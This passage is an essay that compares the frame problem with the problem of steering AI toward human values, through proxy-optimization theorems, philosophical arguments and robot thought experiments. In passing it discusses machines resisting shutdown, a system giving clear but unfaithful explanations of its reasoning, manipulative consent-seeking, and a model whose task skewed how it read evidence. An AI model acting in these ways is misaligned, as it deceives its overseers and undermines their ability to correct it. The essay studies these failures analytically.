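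Their example is a system that recommends videos and posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. People's attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers use only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the system starts with little revenue or engagement and plenty of the other two:

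| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout. The true value rises at first, because revenue and engagement were scarce, but ends up lower than at the start.

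The loss in this example is limited because no attribute falls below zero. The main theorem describes when the loss can be as large as one likes. It has two conditions. One is that, for any level of value, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The other is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The proof then goes as follows:

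1. Choose any level of value, however low. Among the possible states at least that good, find the one with the highest proxy score.
2. Reduce an omitted attribute slightly, and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.
3. The proxy score is now higher than in any state that meets the chosen level, so the new state must fall below that level.
4. A robot that gets close enough to the highest possible proxy score will therefore also end up below it.

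The boundedness condition excludes some simple cases. If gaining a unit of revenue always reduced well-being by one unit, and people valued the two equally, the robot could keep trading one for the other without changing the total. Usually this is not possible, because each further gain is worth less or requires a larger sacrifice, so the condition seems realistic for most things people care about.

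The theorem doesn't establish how soon the harm begins, and the system in the table did a lot of good before it did harm. The theorem also applies only to a proxy that ignores an attribute completely. A reward model trained on human preferences may respond at least slightly to almost everything people care about. Such a model can still go wrong under heavy optimization, but this theorem does not prove that it will.

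Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a strict form of inertia as one remedy. If the robot must keep every attribute that the proxy omits exactly as it was, and the proxy values the other attributes as people do, then any increase in the proxy is a real gain. They admit that this requirement is hard to impose when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown.

People can also keep revising the goal to include whatever currently matters most. In the table, revenue and engagement are the right things to increase at the start. Once all four numbers reach 5, no further trade is worthwhile, and the designers should stop the system. Revising the goal guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining this with the first remedy leads to the best possible state. So the theorem is a stronger argument against giving a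 machine a fixed goal and leaving it alone than against proxy objectives in general.

### Mistakes about what a machine can do

People also leave things out of a goal because they have false beliefs about what the machine can do. An owner who thinks a robot can't jump onto the table won't forbid it, as Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) point out in *Expectation Alignment*. In their simplest example, a machine can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor mistakes each for the other. No reward function can then both look right to the supervisor and produce the safe result.

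This steering failure begins with a mistake about the effects of an action, the original subject of the frame problem. But the supervisor makes this mistake, while the machine may know what both switches do.

Side effects can also arise because a machine's own model of the world is incomplete, as Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. A robot whose model doesn't include spoons can't protect them, however good its goal is. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, warn that learned models may lead people to write incomplete goals more often. But if a learned model is detailed enough, the planner may detect side effects that its users never thought of.

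### Shared relevance and shared values

Michael Cannon, a philosopher, thinks the two problems are much closer than this. For Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, the general form of the frame problem is "all but identical" with the problem of aligning AI with human values. An AI that responds to climate change by getting rid of humans has solved the stated problem but not the relevant one. Cannon argues as follows:

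1. What has value for a being depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to a being depends on what kind of being it is.
3. What has value for a being therefore depends on what kind of being it is.
4. Similar beings will share values.
5. If AI and humans are similar beings, they will therefore share values.

Cannon concludes that designers should make AI as similar to humans as possible. He draws on enactive theories of mind, which hold that living things find some things relevant because they must keep themselves alive. An AI of this kind would have a body, live among people, use tools, and depend on its own activity to survive.

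The fourth step is the weakest, because a creature's kind of being may limit what it can value without determining what it does value. A burglar and a security guard are the same kind of being and pay attention to the same locks, cameras and windows, but they want opposite outcomes. Cannon largely concedes this when he writes that similarity "far from guarantees alignment" and notes that humans threaten one another with nuclear weapons.

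Cannon's proposal could even make the steering problem worse. He begins with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that a machine sent for coffee will resist being switched off, because it then couldn't fetch the coffee. An AI that had to keep itself alive would have a motive to resist from the start, whatever anyone asked it to do. Cannon acknowledges a different drawback, that a more human AI might lose the advantages of a tireless machine.

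His criticism of common definitions of intelligence is stronger. If intelligence means only the ability to solve a given problem, someone else has to specify the problem. The example of the burglar and the guard shows that understanding the situation isn't enough to determine the problem either.

### Moral judgement without complete rules

A more limited connection concerns rules. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons (2009) argue that the lessons of the frame problem support the view that no set of general principles without exceptions captures all of morality, and that people don't need such principles to master it.

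The first claim is close to moral particularism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines this as the view that principles in no way determine whether an action is right. On this view, whether an action is right depends on how the morally relevant features combine in the particular case. It is usually right to return a borrowed kitchen knife, for example, but not if the owner has just threatened to stab someone. A rule could include this exception, but there will be others, much as McCarthy and Hayes could never finish listing what might go wrong with a telephone call.

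The frame problem supports the claim about mastery better than the claim about morality itself. A cyclist stays upright without knowing the laws of mechanics, yet those laws hold without exception. People could likewise judge well without relying on moral principles, even if a complete set existed. Language models also give the claim about mastery some support, since they often judge sensibly about harm even though no programmer wrote rules for those judgements. Designers who want a machine to understand human values may therefore not need a complete moral theory.

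### Values in a changing world

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies the frame problem to values over time. It describes an "extended frame problem", in which any fixed encoding of values will fit badly in the new situations that the AI itself creates. Developers can correct for ordinary changes in the data by retraining, but Spizzirri thinks the extended frame problem is worse because the concepts themselves change meaning, so even new data about people's preferences will use outdated concepts.

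Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. It later learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect what it computed. Spizzirri says that the original encoding can't distinguish clear explanations from faithful ones, because that distinction did not exist when the developers created the encoding. Similarly, a system may obtain its users' consent only because it has cultivated their trust.

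These examples don't quite support the claim. People have always been able to give clear but false explanations, and courts have long set aside agreements obtained by abusing a position of trust. Training on human writing exposes a model to both distinctions many times. The developers in the example chose a poor measure of transparency. This is an ordinary proxy problem, which can arise without any change in the concept.

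Some questions really are new, such as whether honesty requires people to label text that an AI helped them write, and a fixed list of rules may well answer them badly. But a fixed instruction can refer to something that changes, as "follow the current law" does. Christiano's proposal that an AI should do what its user would choose after long deliberation does the same. Spizzirri could say that such an instruction isn't really fixed, and he explicitly objects only to specifications that have stopped updating. With that qualification, the claim is plausible but much weaker. It amounts to a warning that a machine should not apply the law of inertia to values by assuming that today's rules will suit every future situation.

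### What unlimited computation would solve

Christiano's box that runs any algorithm in a single step is a good way to separate the two problems. With such a box, Dennett's R1D1 could derive every consequence of its plan before the bomb went off. These would include the conclusion about the bomb and millions of useless ones about walls and wheels. Deriving the useless ones would take no extra time, so R2D1 would not need to sort the consequences into relevant and irrelevant. The time needed to work through a whole system of beliefs, which was the main obstacle in Fodor's argument, would not matter either.

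With unlimited computing power, the machine would no longer have to choose what to ignore, but some of the frame problem would remain. If the premises don't establish that object A is still blue in the garden, no amount of computing will prove it. The machine would also need suitable concepts, as Goodman's "grue" shows.

The box helps much less with the steering problem. Suppose R1D1's only goal is to get its battery out of the room, and it can push the bomb into a corridor full of people. With the box, it would work out exactly what would happen to them, but its goal would give it no reason to reject the plan. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem holds whatever method the robot uses to optimize, so a better method only reaches the bad result sooner. The box could carry out the long deliberation in Christiano's proposal, but a person would still have to decide that this deliberation was the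 right thing to compute.

### Can one problem remain after the other is solved?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a general reason to think that solving the frame problem would leave the steering problem unsolved. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states the thesis that an agent's ultimate aim could in principle be almost anything, however intelligent or unintelligent the agent is. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An AI could be extremely good at all of these, and notice everything relevant to its goal, even if its only goal were to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

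Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent. He also says the thesis is about what is possible and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give an AI any particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people often treat this possibility as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. The complaint is fair, but the possibility alone shows that solving the frame problem doesn't logically guarantee solving the steering problem.

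In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object to using the orthogonality thesis to support warnings about AI. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, whereas the thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal. An argument that combines the two claims therefore uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine with general intelligence could presumably also reconsider its goals.

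That ability wouldn't ensure a good outcome, because the machine would need some standard for judging its goals. If that standard were the amount of sand counted, it would keep counting. Müller and Cannon could answer that such a machine isn't intelligent in the general sense, which would make steering part of building AGI.

A different objection is that relevance depends on goals. The tea robot needs different facts to make tea than to clean the cupboard, so a machine with no goal would have no basis for finding anything relevant. This is true, but a machine could find what is relevant to any goal someone specifies, including a bad one, just as a librarian can find books relevant to a reader's question without caring about the answer.

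Goals can also distort judgements of relevance. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 interpreted the same evidence differently when it had a task to finish. Bad steering can therefore make a machine worse at judging what is relevant, even if the two abilities are separate in principle.

A solution to the steering problem could also leave the frame problem unsolved. Christiano compares a program with Hugh, a human who has the same abilities. If Hugh would overlook the bomb on the wagon, a program that overlooks it too can still be as useful as Hugh.

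The two problems overlap most when a request is vague. Suppose the tea robot is about to use the last of the milk. If it doesn't foresee that the carton will be empty, it has failed to work out a consequence of its action, and the mistake has nothing to do with its goals. If it foresees this but doesn't realize that it matters, because nobody mentioned breakfast, it has to work out what the owner wants in order to find what is relevant. In that case, better judgement of relevance would also make the robot easier to steer. But the robot may know that the owner wants milk tomorrow and use it anyway, because its score depends only on today's tea. Better judgement of relevance wouldn't help then, since the robot has already found the relevant fact.
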